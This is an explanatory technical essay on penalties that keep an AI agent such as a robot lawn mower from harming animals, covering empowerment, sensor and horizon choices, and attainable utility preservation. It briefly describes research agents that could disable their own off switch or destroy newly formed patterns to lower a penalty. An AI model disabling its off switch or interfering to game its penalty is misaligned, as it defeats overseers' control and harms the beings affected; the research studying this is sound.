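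The ratio depends heavily on how the designer sets up the model, even though these choices make no difference to the hedgehog. With the same pen, the loss from death is 4.9 times the loss from confinement if the horizon is three steps, and 1.9 times if it is ten. If the designer divides each square into four that the hedgehog can tell apart and choose between, every count for the living animal quadruples, so the loss from the pen is still 2.23 bits, but the loss from death rises to 7.93 bits, which is 3.6 times as much.

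Another problem is that the stepwise baseline counts each change only once, so a pen that opens in the morning can incur as large a penalty as one that never opens. With the inaction baseline, the mower would be penalized at every step for as long as the loss lasts, so killing an animal would carry a larger penalty relative to confining it briefly. But that baseline brings back the incentive to undo good deeds.

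A designer could add a large fixed penalty for killing an animal, which seems sensible and probably necessary. Empowerment can't provide the size of that penalty, so the designer would have to judge how bad death is for a hedgehog.

### What the animal actually does

Capacity allows for anything the animal might do. *Effective empowerment* is the same information computed for how the animal actually behaves, without maximizing:

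$$E^{\text{eff}}_n(s;\pi) = I_\pi(A_1,\dots,A_n;\; O_n \mid s) \;\le\; E_n(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the animal's own policy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats effective empowerment as a lower bound on empowerment, because the animal's actual behaviour is one of the possibilities that the maximum covers. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain. At the peak, the hiker has a choice of many trails, which capacity measures. Effective empowerment comes from actually walking down different trails.

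Suppose the hedgehog starts from the middle of the lawn and goes to each of four feeding places equally often. Its effective empowerment is then 2 bits rather than 5.93. A pen that contains all four places doesn't reduce this, and a pen that contains two of them reduces it by 1 bit if the hedgehog divides its visits equally between those two. Squares that the hedgehog never visits no longer count. This is not clearly an improvement, because, as the captive mink showed, how often an animal uses something is a poor guide to how much it matters to the animal.

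A worse problem is that predictable animals score zero. If a hedgehog always heads straight for its nest at dawn, its actions then carry no information, and its effective empowerment is zero. The same is true of a hedgehog that always freezes when a mower approaches. A mower would incur no penalty for running over either hedgehog, even though both had places they could have gone.

Effective empowerment does reflect some changes that leave capacity the same. A hedgehog that has become too frightened to cross the lawn can still reach as many squares as before, but it now reaches fewer of them. Effective empowerment is also easier to estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains AI assistants to increase a person's effective empowerment, points out that an assistant has samples only of what people currently do, not of what they would do under a better policy.

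Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, show how such an estimate can work. They trained a neural network on 800 recorded runs of AI agents playing simple games, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. In one game, an agent that could only move back and forth between two squares scored very low on empowerment, and agents with a way out scored higher. A designer could rarely collect 800 comparable recordings of one hedgehog in a garden, but might pool data from many animals.

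### The appeal and the cost

A major advantage of empowerment is that a designer can calculate it without specifying what the hedgehog wants. Salge and Polani note that the calculation needs only a short-term model of how actions lead to later sensations. A designer could apply the same formula to a toad or a blackbird by changing the list of actions and the model of the animal's senses. The drawback is that empowerment gives full weight to influence the animal has no use for.

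Salge and colleagues hypothesize that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment when they have no specific goal, but acknowledge that the evidence isn't conclusive. If the hypothesis is right, animals would at least tend to avoid losing empowerment. Salge and Polani also cite research in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration, but animals can't report whether they feel the same.

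Even a short-term model has to give the probability of every result for every sequence of actions, including those the animal never tries. Watching the animal isn't always enough to find these probabilities, because the calculation requires the effects of its actions, and a correlation can have another cause. If a timer opens the flap at dusk and hedgehogs also start pushing at dusk, recordings will show that pushing and opening go together, even though the pushing doesn't open the flap.

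The formula also counts only where the animal ends up. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that this can miss choices along the way. Suppose a mower blocks a path so that the hedgehog can still reach either the water bowl or its nest in five steps, but can no longer drink and then go home. The number of end points stays the same. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem by counting whole paths and letting the animal react to what it senses as it goes. On the open lawn, all 3,125 sequences of five actions produce different paths, so the hedgehog's empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to 11.6.

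Empowerment is also hard to compute. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps but nearly 10 million of ten. In the version of the algorithm that Jung and colleagues use, the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, and the designer needs a separate calculation for every state. The calculation is much easier on a grid without noise, because a program can count the squares within reach. It is harder for a hedgehog in a real garden, because the garden is continuous and noisy and the hedgehog has more than five actions.

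Current methods therefore rely on approximations. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) assume that small actions have proportional effects and that noise follows a bell curve. They also treat other agents' actions as noise, and could calculate empowerment for a simulated flock of 125. Their method might suit a hedgehog on open grass, but it would be less reliable near a fence, where one more step has no effect. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier work that maximizes empowerment, as opposed to effective empowerment, at scale in complex continuous settings. A penalty only requires estimating the animal's empowerment, not maximizing it, but it requires an estimate for every state the mower might cause.

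Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, simulate a sample of the paths an agent could take and use the logarithm of the area or volume that these paths reach. When they included this measure in the reward of a simulated drone, its success rate rose from 82% to as much as 99%. The same method could estimate how much of a garden a hedgehog can reach within a minute. It would also change the penalty for death again. A dead hedgehog reaches an area of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the penalty for killing the animal would be infinitely larger than the penalty for confining it to any pen. To make the penalty finite, the designer would have to set a minimum area, and that choice would determine how heavily death is penalized.

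## Choosing the actions, senses and time horizon for an animal's empowerment

An animal's calculated empowerment depends on three things the designer chooses: the *action set*, which lists what the animal can do in the model; the *sensor model*, which specifies which results the animal can tell apart; and the *horizon*, which is how far into the future the calculation runs. The lawn example used five moves, a sense of position and a horizon of five steps. These choices were convenient, but different ones would have changed which of the mower's actions count as harmful.

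### Which actions to include

The simplest rule is to include everything the animal's body can do. A hedgehog can run, so under this rule an approaching mower hardly lowers its empowerment until the mower is very close. But hedgehogs ran away in only 15 of the 100 mower trials. Suppose we consider only whether the hedgehog ends up in the mower's path. If running always works, the hedgehog has 1 bit of empowerment. If a freezing reflex overrides its attempts to run 85 times out of 100, it has only 0.08 bits. We can't tell from the trials which figure is right.

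Fences in western North America provide clearer evidence against the simple rule. *Is it the road or the fence?* (Jones, Jakes and colleagues, 2022) describes the pronghorn, a fast-running hoofed animal of the plains, as reluctant to jump fences. It usually crawls under the bottom wire, whereas mule deer in the same region jump over. *The impacts of anthropogenic linear features on the space-use patterns* (Hart, Picardi and Avgar, 2026) suggests that snow can close the gap under the wire, and mentions that hundreds of pronghorn starved or froze in 1983 because snow piled up near fences had kept them from crossing. In a model that lets pronghorn jump, those fences would not have reduced the animals' options.

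Listing only what an animal has done carries the opposite risk of leaving out actions it could take. A designer who watched only a hedgehog raised in a walled garden would never see it squeeze through a fence. The designer would leave squeezing off the list, and a gap in the fence would then add nothing to the hedgehog's calculated empowerment. Drawing on records of many animals in varied places is safer, and those records may also include rare acts that matter in an emergency.

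An animal's energy also limits what it can do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines *feasible empowerment*, which counts only the action sequences that the agent's starting budget allows. Suppose each move uses one unit of the hedgehog's energy and standing still uses none. With three units left and a five-step horizon, it can reach 25 squares instead of 61, so its empowerment is 4.64 bits instead of 5.93. If a mower repeatedly drove the hedgehog across the lawn, its ordinary empowerment would be the same afterwards, because every square would still be within walking distance, but its feasible empowerment would fall.

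The designer must also decide how large a single action is. It could be one step or a whole journey, such as going to the nest, the water bowl, the feeding ground or the next garden. With those four journeys the hedgehog has 2 bits of empowerment. Closing the gap in the fence removes one journey and lowers this by 0.42 bits, wherever the hedgehog is. If actions are single steps and the horizon is five steps, closing a gap more than five steps away has no effect on empowerment. Journeys make long horizons manageable, but whoever lists them decides in advance which places count.

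Calls and scent marks are actions as well. If a hedgehog could leave one mark and later smell whether it had done so, every place it can reach would count twice, and its empowerment would rise by 1 bit. Washing the mark away would then reduce its empowerment almost half as much as shutting it in the pen of 13 squares, which was a reduction of 2.23 bits. Calls fade at once, and empowerment depends only on what the animal senses at the end of the horizon. Calling therefore adds nothing to a bird's empowerment unless the bird can later perceive some effect, such as another bird coming closer.

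### Fixed plans and reactions

Klyubin and colleagues assumed that the animal chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, which is called *open-loop* control. Under *closed-loop* control, the animal can change course as it goes. Suppose the fence has a gap at each end, and the hedgehog has time to reach only one of them. The mower will park in front of one gap at random, and the hedgehog can see which one before it has to turn left or right. With a fixed plan, the hedgehog gets out half the time it tries, so its empowerment is 0.32 bits. If it can react, it gets out whenever it tries, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

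Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because an animal that can react could also follow a fixed plan. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most scenarios, but the example suggests it may be large near a machine that moves unpredictably.

Animals do react, so the closed-loop version seems the better choice. But it assumes that the animal reacts in the best possible way, which a frightened hedgehog may not do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) addresses a similar problem with people by making its measure of power depend on what they know and how well they can reason. A version for hedgehogs would need a model of how they make decisions.

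### What the animal can perceive

Klyubin and colleagues showed how much the sensor model matters using an agent and a box on an endless grid. They calculated the agent's five-step empowerment from different squares around the box, and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could perceive the box.

| | Fixed box (bits) | Pushable box (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't perceive the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 |
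| Agent perceives the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box has the same effect as a parked mower, whether or not the agent perceives the box. A pushable box blocks nothing, but if the agent perceives it, reaching the same square with the box in two different places counts as two results. The agent can then reach about 221 results from the best starting square, instead of 61.

Suppose a garden machine takes away a light flowerpot that the hedgehog could push around. The hedgehog's empowerment could fall by between 0 and 1.86 bits, depending on where the hedgehog is and whether the designer thinks it perceives the pot's position. At 1.86 bits, losing the pot would count for almost as much as confinement in the pen, which is surely too much unless the hedgehog had some use for the pot.

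Shah and colleagues write the sensor model as a matrix. The state is a list of numbers $X_t$, and the *sensor matrix* $C$ selects the parts that count:

$$Y_t = C X_t$$

For the hedgehog at position $(x_h, y_h)$ and the flowerpot at $(x_p, y_p)$, a model in which the hedgehog perceives only its own position would be

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_h \\ y_h \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_h \\ y_h \\ x_p \\ y_p \end{pmatrix}$$

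Two more rows would add the pot. Shah and colleagues also add random noise to $Y_t$, which limits how finely the animal can tell results apart. Without noise, an animal on a continuous lawn could distinguish infinitely many positions, so its empowerment would be infinite.

In their simulated flock, each agent perceived only its own heading, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that perceived their neighbours through a simple artificial retina formed cohesive, aligned groups. The agents in the two projects also maximized different quantities, so their sensors may not fully explain why the flocks behaved differently.

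### Smell, echo and magnetism

A designer can easily model an animal with human senses by accident. A model based on camera images distinguishes squares by position, but an animal that relies on smell may recognize places by their scent. If the 61 squares had only four scents between them and the hedgehog used no other cue, its empowerment would be 2 bits instead of 5.93. Strong-smelling clippings all over the lawn could then reduce it to zero without blocking any squares. Similarly, a bat that navigates by echo might lose no empowerment when someone switches off a garden light but a great deal when a machine emits ultrasound.

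Magnetic senses are even easier to overlook. *Can Low-Level Exposure to Radiofrequency Fields Effect Cognitive Behaviour in Laboratory Animals?* describes a study in which Engels and colleagues tested migratory European robins amid the electromagnetic background of an urban area. The birds failed to turn north, their normal direction in spring, until the researchers shielded the test site with grounded aluminium plates. A bird that can choose among eight compass headings has 3 bits of empowerment. If it loses its magnetic compass and has no other cue to direction, its empowerment falls to zero, even though nothing blocks its way.

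*Weak Broadband Electromagnetic Fields are More Disruptive to Magnetic Compass Orientation* reports that weak noise spread over many frequencies disrupted robins more than strong fields confined to a narrow band did, so a designer can't assume that stronger fields do more harm. The review *Exploiting common senses* reports that biologists have found it difficult to identify the receptors for the magnetic sense because magnetic fields pass through an animal's tissues. It also reports that even domestic chickens use a magnetic sense to find their way around their home range.

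### Losses the animal can't perceive

Animals cannot perceive some of the losses they suffer. *Mouthparts of the bumblebee (Bombus terrestris) exhibit poor acuity* describes tests of four pesticides in a sugar solution that imitated nectar. Bumblebees did not avoid the solutions even at lethal doses, and only extremely high concentrations changed the firing of their taste neurons. In an accurate sensor model, drinking from a poisoned flower therefore produces the same reading as drinking from a clean one. If a robot sprays half a meadow, the bees' measured options do not fall as they drink. The loss appears only if the time horizon is long enough for the poison to weaken or kill them.

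The designer could add the pesticide to the sensor model anyway, but this might make matters worse. If the flowers are otherwise alike, clean and poisoned ones would then count as two results, and spraying half of them would raise the bee's empowerment. Overly rich senses also cause a more general problem. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Every sequence of actions then produces a different result, so the agent's empowerment is the same everywhere. A hedgehog with such a memory would have 11.6 bits of empowerment over five steps both on the open lawn and in the pen, so penning it would not lower its empowerment.

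An animal may also be unaware of an option whose result it could perceive. The gap that the neighbour cut yesterday adds to the hedgehog's empowerment before the hedgehog finds it, because the hedgehog would notice if it were in the next garden. But Salge and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent's knowledge of its situation limits its empowerment. Suppose the hedgehog can push one of two flaps, and only one of them opens each night. If it can tell which, it can choose whether to leave, and it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it can't, either push gets it out half the time, and it has no empowerment. A penalty based on this version would apply when a machine confuses an animal, but it would give little weight to options the animal might discover later, so a designer may want to calculate both versions.

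### How far ahead to look

The choice of horizon can decide whether a fence counts as a harm at all. Suppose the hedgehog is on open ground and a long straight fence to the north cuts it off from every square six or more rows away on that side. Without the fence, it could reach $2(n-k)+1$ squares in the $k$th row to the north within $n$ steps. Adding up the rows beyond the fence gives the number of squares it loses:

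$$\sum_{k=6}^{n}\big(2(n-k)+1\big) = 1 + 3 + 5 + \dots + (2n-11) = (n-5)^2$$

This applies from $n = 6$ upwards, and at $n = 5$ the fence is just out of reach. Since the hedgehog could have reached $2n^2+2n+1$ squares, its loss in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{2n^2+2n+1}{2n^2+2n+1-(n-5)^2}$$

The table compares this endless fence with one that stops 20 squares to either side of the hedgehog, so that the animal can walk around it.

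| Horizon (steps) | Squares within reach, no fence | Squares lost, endless fence | Loss (bits) | Squares lost, short fence | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 221 | 25 | 0.17 | 25 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 841 | 225 | 0.45 | 225 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 5,101 | 2,025 | 0.73 | 882 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 2,002,001 | 990,025 | 0.98 | 882 | less than 0.001 |

The endless fence cuts off less than half of the squares however long the horizon is, so the loss never reaches 1 bit, even if the only water lies on the far side. A model that included thirst would do better, because the hedgehog would die within a long enough horizon and lose all its empowerment. But the designer would then have to know that hedgehogs need water and how long they can go without it.

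A longer horizon doesn't always reveal more harm. Over 20 steps the hedgehog can't get around the short fence, but over 1,000 steps the detour hardly matters. Both horizons are reasonable, since a 40-step detour means little to an animal that has all night but may be fatal to one that is fleeing.

In a maze of 100 squares, Klyubin and colleagues found that the difference in empowerment between the most and least empowered squares rose and then fell as the horizon lengthened. It was 1.3 bits over one step, 2.1 bits over two or five, and 1.9 bits over ten. Over 100 steps the difference disappears, according to Salge and colleagues, because the agent can then reach every square from every other. A horizon can also be too short. Over one step, an agent in a tiny room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field.

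The animal's lifespan sets an upper limit on the time horizon. Rasmussen and colleagues note that most research puts a hedgehog's average lifespan at about two years. Over a ten-year horizon, the typical hedgehog will be dead with or without the mower, so the mower could kill it tonight without lowering its empowerment.

### Horizons from real movements

Tracking-collar data give designers a better basis for the time horizon than an arbitrary number of steps. In *Hidden Markov movement models reveal diverse seasonal movement patterns*, Paterson, Johnston and colleagues (2023) analysed 65,801 daily movements by 150 female pronghorn in Wyoming. The median distance between an animal's positions on successive mornings was 1.15 km. A statistical model separated local movement, averaging 1.17 km a day, from longer travel, averaging 3.64 km a day. For pronghorn in Alberta, Jones and colleagues define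 the area available to an animal by a radius of 6.7 km, because nine out of ten displacements over four days were shorter than that.

Seasonal journeys are much longer. *Comparing Habitat Suitability and Connectivity Modeling Methods for Conserving Pronghorn Migrations* classes pronghorn as long-distance migrants if they travel more than 50 km in both migration seasons, and Hart and colleagues mention journeys of hundreds of kilometres to escape severe winters. If each square in the fence example is a kilometre wide, the endless fence doesn't reduce a pronghorn's empowerment over a typical day's travel, but reduces it by 0.73 bits over a 50 km migration.

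These distances show how far pronghorn moved, but empowerment depends on what they could do. The longest daily movement that Paterson and colleagues recorded was 50.5 km, so a one-day horizon could mean about 1 km or about 50 km. A pronghorn probably couldn't travel 50 km every day, which is another reason to include an energy budget.

Ranges also vary between seasons and studies. Hart and colleagues estimate that pronghorn in Utah use an average of 0.67 square kilometres in February and 0.38 in July, with standard errors about as large as the averages. A circular range of 0.67 square kilometres would be about 920 metres across, less than the median day's movement in Wyoming. The populations and methods differ, so a designer shouldn't apply a horizon from one study everywhere.

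Pronghorn in the same region also differ in how they move. In *The role of spatiotemporal variation in resources in the diverse movement strategies*, Becker, Ortega and colleagues (2025) classified 239 pronghorn in Wyoming. Some stayed in one area all year, some migrated between the same two ranges, and others used different summer or winter ranges from year to year. They needed nearly two years of data on each animal to tell the groups apart. A one-year horizon might cover everything a resident needs but miss a range that a more flexible migrant will depend on the following winter.

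The 1983 deaths show how much such a forecast may have to include. A pronghorn could have crawled under the same fences on a dry autumn day, so a calculation covering the next week would have shown little loss. A model would have had to run until midwinter and include the chance of deep snow to count the danger.

The number of action sequences grows too quickly for anyone to run such a model one step at a time. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut called *impoverished empowerment*, which calculates empowerment over a few steps, keeps only the sequences that contribute most, and continues from where they end. If a designer keeps 20 of the hedgehog's five-step sequences, extending them to ten steps means checking 62,500 sequences instead of nearly 10 million. But this method might discard the only route to water, because it treats that route like any other.

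### Making the result less arbitrary

A designer can soften the cutoff at $n$ steps by replacing the fixed horizon with a random one, as Ji and colleagues do. The calculation then has the same chance of stopping at every step, though the designer still has to choose the average horizon. If the average is five steps, about a third of the horizons last six steps or more, so a fence just beyond the fifth step has some effect.

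Another approach is to calculate the loss over several horizons and use the largest. This would detect the short fence, which reduces empowerment most at intermediate horizons, but it would exaggerate trivial obstructions. A mower parked on the next square leaves the hedgehog with four possible results after one step instead of five, a loss of 0.32 bits. That is nearly twice the loss from the endless fence over ten steps. A weighted average would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much an hour's obstruction matters compared with a season's.

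Better data can narrow the choices. *Social–ecological predictors of spotted hyena navigation through a shared landscape* reports that six hyenas quickly crossed the boundary fences of protected areas in 49% of their encounters with them and turned back in 43%. The fences were passable, but how passable depends on why the hyenas turned back. The ability to cross would give a hyena 0.35 bits of empowerment if every retreat followed a failed attempt, and a full bit if every retreat was by choice.

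Jones and colleagues used tracking data in a way that could also supply an action set. They compared each four-hour movement by 55 pronghorn with five random alternatives, drawn from the distances and turns that the same animal usually made. These alternatives are a realistic list of what a pronghorn might do next. The pronghorn tended to avoid movements that crossed fences or roads. However, animals that live among fences may make shorter movements because of them, and the model would then treat this effect as a limit of the animal's body.

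The bumblebee study is a good example to follow for sensor models because it combined a behavioural test with recordings from taste neurons. The behaviour alone would have been ambiguous, since a bee might taste a pesticide and drink it anyway.

Where the data run out, a cautious designer could calculate the loss under every plausible model and penalize the worst:

$$d_{\text{worst}}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \max_{m \in M}\, \max\big(E_m(s'_t) - E_m(s_t),\; 0\big)$$

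Here $M$ is the set of plausible models, each with its own action set, sensor model and horizon. This protects animals whose abilities are uncertain, but adding a model can never lower the penalty and may raise it. If hedgehogs perceive flowerpots in just one model, moving a flowerpot can add up to 1.86 bits to the penalty, even if no real hedgehog has ever noticed one. With enough models, the penalty would keep the mower in its dock. The method also offers no protection against harms that every model omits, such as radio noise if no model of a robin includes a magnetic sense.

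Models with more distinguishable results also tend to produce larger losses, so the maximum could usually come from them. Dividing each loss by the animal's baseline empowerment would make death a 100% loss in every model, but it would distort other comparisons. For example, the endless fence would count as a 6% loss over 50 steps, while the mower on the next square would count as a 14% loss over one step.

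A set of plausible models may be more useful for finding out which comparisons a designer can trust. In every model, killing the hedgehog reduces its empowerment at least as much as penning it in does, because a dead animal has none. But whether the endless fence is worse than a mower parked beside the hedgehog depends on the model. Over five steps, the mower lowers empowerment by 0.07 bits and the fence doesn't lower it at all, whereas over 50 steps the fence lowers it by 0.73 bits and the mower by less than 0.001. When the order reverses like this, the designer needs other evidence about hedgehogs to decide which is worse.

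## Attainable utility over randomly sampled goals

Empowerment depends on which outcomes an animal can bring about, regardless of what goals they serve. Attainable utility instead estimates how well an individual could achieve each goal on a list. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed penalizing an AI agent for changing these estimates, a method they called *attainable utility preservation*. Goals used only to compute the penalty are called *auxiliary goals*.

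### The original method

Each auxiliary goal is a reward function $R_i$ that gives every state a score. One goal might give the mower a point for each step it spends in its dock, and another a point for each step on the patio. The quantity $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total score the mower could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. A score $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

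$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

The size of this sum depends on the units of the scores, so Turner and colleagues divide it by the agent's total ability if it does nothing:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

An action that removes all the agent's abilities therefore costs exactly $\beta$ points.

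The argument for the method is that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later. By then the agent may have broken something the corrected reward requires. Nobody knows the correct reward in advance, but an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably be able to pursue that one too.

### Experiments with random goals

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent could cause harm by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a walking person, disabling its own off switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it could rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt. The reward did not account for any of these side effects. For each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random score between 0 and 1.

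The full method, which used a world model to look several steps ahead, avoided the side effect in all five worlds. An agent without a penalty failed in three, and relative reachability failed in two. In the crate world, five random goals were enough for the method to avoid the side effect. If an agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve others, the researchers would have expected to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't push the crate into the corner".

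Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife is a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns and can wreck fragile green patterns on the way. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could not learn a separate random score for each. Instead, the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the only auxiliary goal.

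| Task | Side effects, compared with the same agent without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A single goal can work, but the choice of goal matters. A cruder goal, a random weighted sum of the pixels, halved the side effects in the last task but reduced them only slightly in the others. The researchers were surprised that using four or eight goals gave worse results than using one.

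A simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, protected the green patterns better in two of the tasks but earned less reward. Penalties measured against the starting state also encourage interference, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that this one led the agent to destroy newly formed patterns. A mower with this penalty could lower it by getting rid of a litter of hedgehogs born after the mower was installed.

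### Later work on the weight

The weight $\beta$ can be derived from theory in one special case. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) considers an agent that doesn't know its true reward but has a fixed chance $p$ of learning it at each step. Until then, its best policy is to maximize the average of the rewards it considers possible, minus a penalty for losing the ability to pursue them. The weight of that penalty is $p/(1-p)$, or about 0.01 if $p$ is 1%. But this argument assumes that someone will eventually give the agent a new goal. A hedgehog never gives the mower a goal, so the argument justifies protecting the mower's abilities but not the hedgehog's.

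Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is running:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last step caused harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a harmful step raises the weight by 0.099 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.001. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below $\alpha$ if doing nothing is harmless and the agent learns of each harm.

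They compared this rule with a fixed weight in a grid world with eight species that are abundant in summer and sparse in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, the fixed-weight agent had a harm score of 88 and the calibrated agent had 61. In winter, the fixed-weight agent scored 19 and the calibrated agent scored 55, because the calibrated agent was less cautious and visited 36 cells instead of 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because each cell held fewer animals, but the harm to the animals was still nearly three times as high.

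The rule controls how often harm occurs, not how bad it is. If a mower hits nothing for weeks, its penalty weight falls steadily to the minimum the designer allows, making it less cautious. The mower would also need to detect when it had hurt something, and injured hedgehogs often go unnoticed.

### Whose abilities the penalty protects

In that grid world, each auxiliary goal was to avoid harming one of the species. But the penalty still measured the agent's own ability to achieve those goals, not what the animals could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options.

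A small calculation shows how little a hedgehog's death might affect the mower's abilities. Suppose the hedgehog stands still on the lawn of 49 squares and the grass doesn't matter. The mower can be on any of 48 squares while the hedgehog is alive, or on any of 49 once it is dead. Each auxiliary goal gives each of these 97 states a random score between 0 and 1. If the mower plans far enough ahead for travel time not to matter, its attainable utility is the best score it can reach.

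The best of $n$ such scores averages $n/(n+1)$. While the hedgehog is alive, the mower can reach all 97 combinations, since it could still run the animal over later, and the best score averages 0.990. Once the hedgehog is dead, 49 combinations remain and the best score averages 0.980. Killing the hedgehog therefore reduces the mower's attainable utility by about 1%. With $\beta = 0.67$, the weight used in the 2019 experiments, the penalty is 0.007 points, far less than the two points the mower would lose by going around.

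A weight above about 200 would make the detour worthwhile. But the calculation gives the same penalty for breaking a flowerpot, so the mower would be equally careful with both.

The agent in the 2019 experiments avoided the walking person, even though the penalty measured only the agent's own abilities. This was probably because a detour reduced its reward so little that even a small penalty could change its route. With a discount factor of 0.996, arriving one step later lost only 0.4% of the reward.

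### Measuring the animal's abilities instead

To protect the hedgehog, the designer has to calculate what the hedgehog could achieve, using its body, its actions and its chances of success. For an auxiliary goal $g$, let

$$V^h_g(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_h}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k g(s_k) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi,\ \pi_{\text{mower}}\right]$$

Here $g(s_k)$ is the score of the state after $k$ steps, $\pi_{\text{mower}}$ is what the designer assumes the mower will do, and $\Pi_h$ is the set of policies a hedgehog could follow. That set depends on the same judgments as an action set and a sensor model. The penalty is then

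$$d(s_t;\, s'_t) = \sum_g P(g)\,\max\big(V^h_g(s'_t) - V^h_g(s_t),\; 0\big)$$

where $P(g)$ is the *goal prior*, the probability of sampling each goal.

This penalty counts only losses. Turner and colleagues also counted gains in the original penalty so that the agent would not disable its off switch, but people do not need to be able to shut down a hedgehog. A designer could keep the two-sided penalty for the mower's abilities and add a one-sided penalty for the hedgehog's.

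The formula also compares the hedgehog's ability to reach each goal, one goal at a time, before averaging. If the mower blocks the way to the next garden and clears a path to a compost heap, the hedgehog's average ability may stay the same, but the penalty still counts the loss of the garden. However, like any penalty on lost options, it also counts losses that are good for the animal, such as being fenced off from a pond.

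The results depend heavily on how the designer samples the goals. The table compares two sampling methods, again ignoring travel time. In the first, each goal gives random scores to the 49 squares and to being dead. In the second, each goal is to reach one randomly chosen square.

| Situation | Random scores: best score | Loss | One random square: chance of reaching it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
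| Whole lawn | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pen of 13 squares | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Dead | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |

With random scores, the pen hardly matters, because the best of 13 random squares is almost as good as the best of 49. Death is about nine times as bad as the pen, though a dead hedgehog still scores 0.5 on average, because a random goal is as likely to give death a high score as any other state. With random squares, death is only 1.4 times as bad as the pen. To avoid a certainty of penning the hedgehog in, the mower would accept an 11% risk of killing it with random scores and a 73% risk with random squares, though neither figure is based on facts about hedgehogs.

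### Published methods that take others into account

The nearest published method is by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*. Their agent doesn't know what others want, but it has a probability distribution over their possible value functions. If $V_{ij}$ is the $j$th guess about individual $i$, the agent receives an extra reward at the end of its task, in state $s$, proportional to

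$$\sum_i c_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_{ij}(s)$$

The *caring coefficient* $c_i$ sets how much individual $i$ counts. In one test, two agents needed the same key. The first agent lost 1 point by returning it but saved the second agent 90 points, so it returned the key whenever the second agent's coefficient was above 1/90.

In another test, agents could move a doll that others would want later. An agent rewarded for the others' average value put the doll closer to most of them. An agent that got no credit for improvements left it in place, because moving it would have made it harder for one of the others to reach. The second agent's objective is close to the hedgehog formula, but uses the starting state as its baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a rule based on the worst-off individual, which would matter in a garden with many animals.

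This framework can include the hedgehog, but it doesn't specify what hedgehogs value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how to obtain a realistic distribution, and that different individuals' values may be on very different scales.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* does specify a distribution, in which the agent's future task is to reach a state chosen uniformly at random. A task that takes $N$ steps is worth $\gamma^N$. The agent gets credit only for tasks that it could also have completed after following the baseline, which removes the incentive to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish away in every episode without this condition and never with it.

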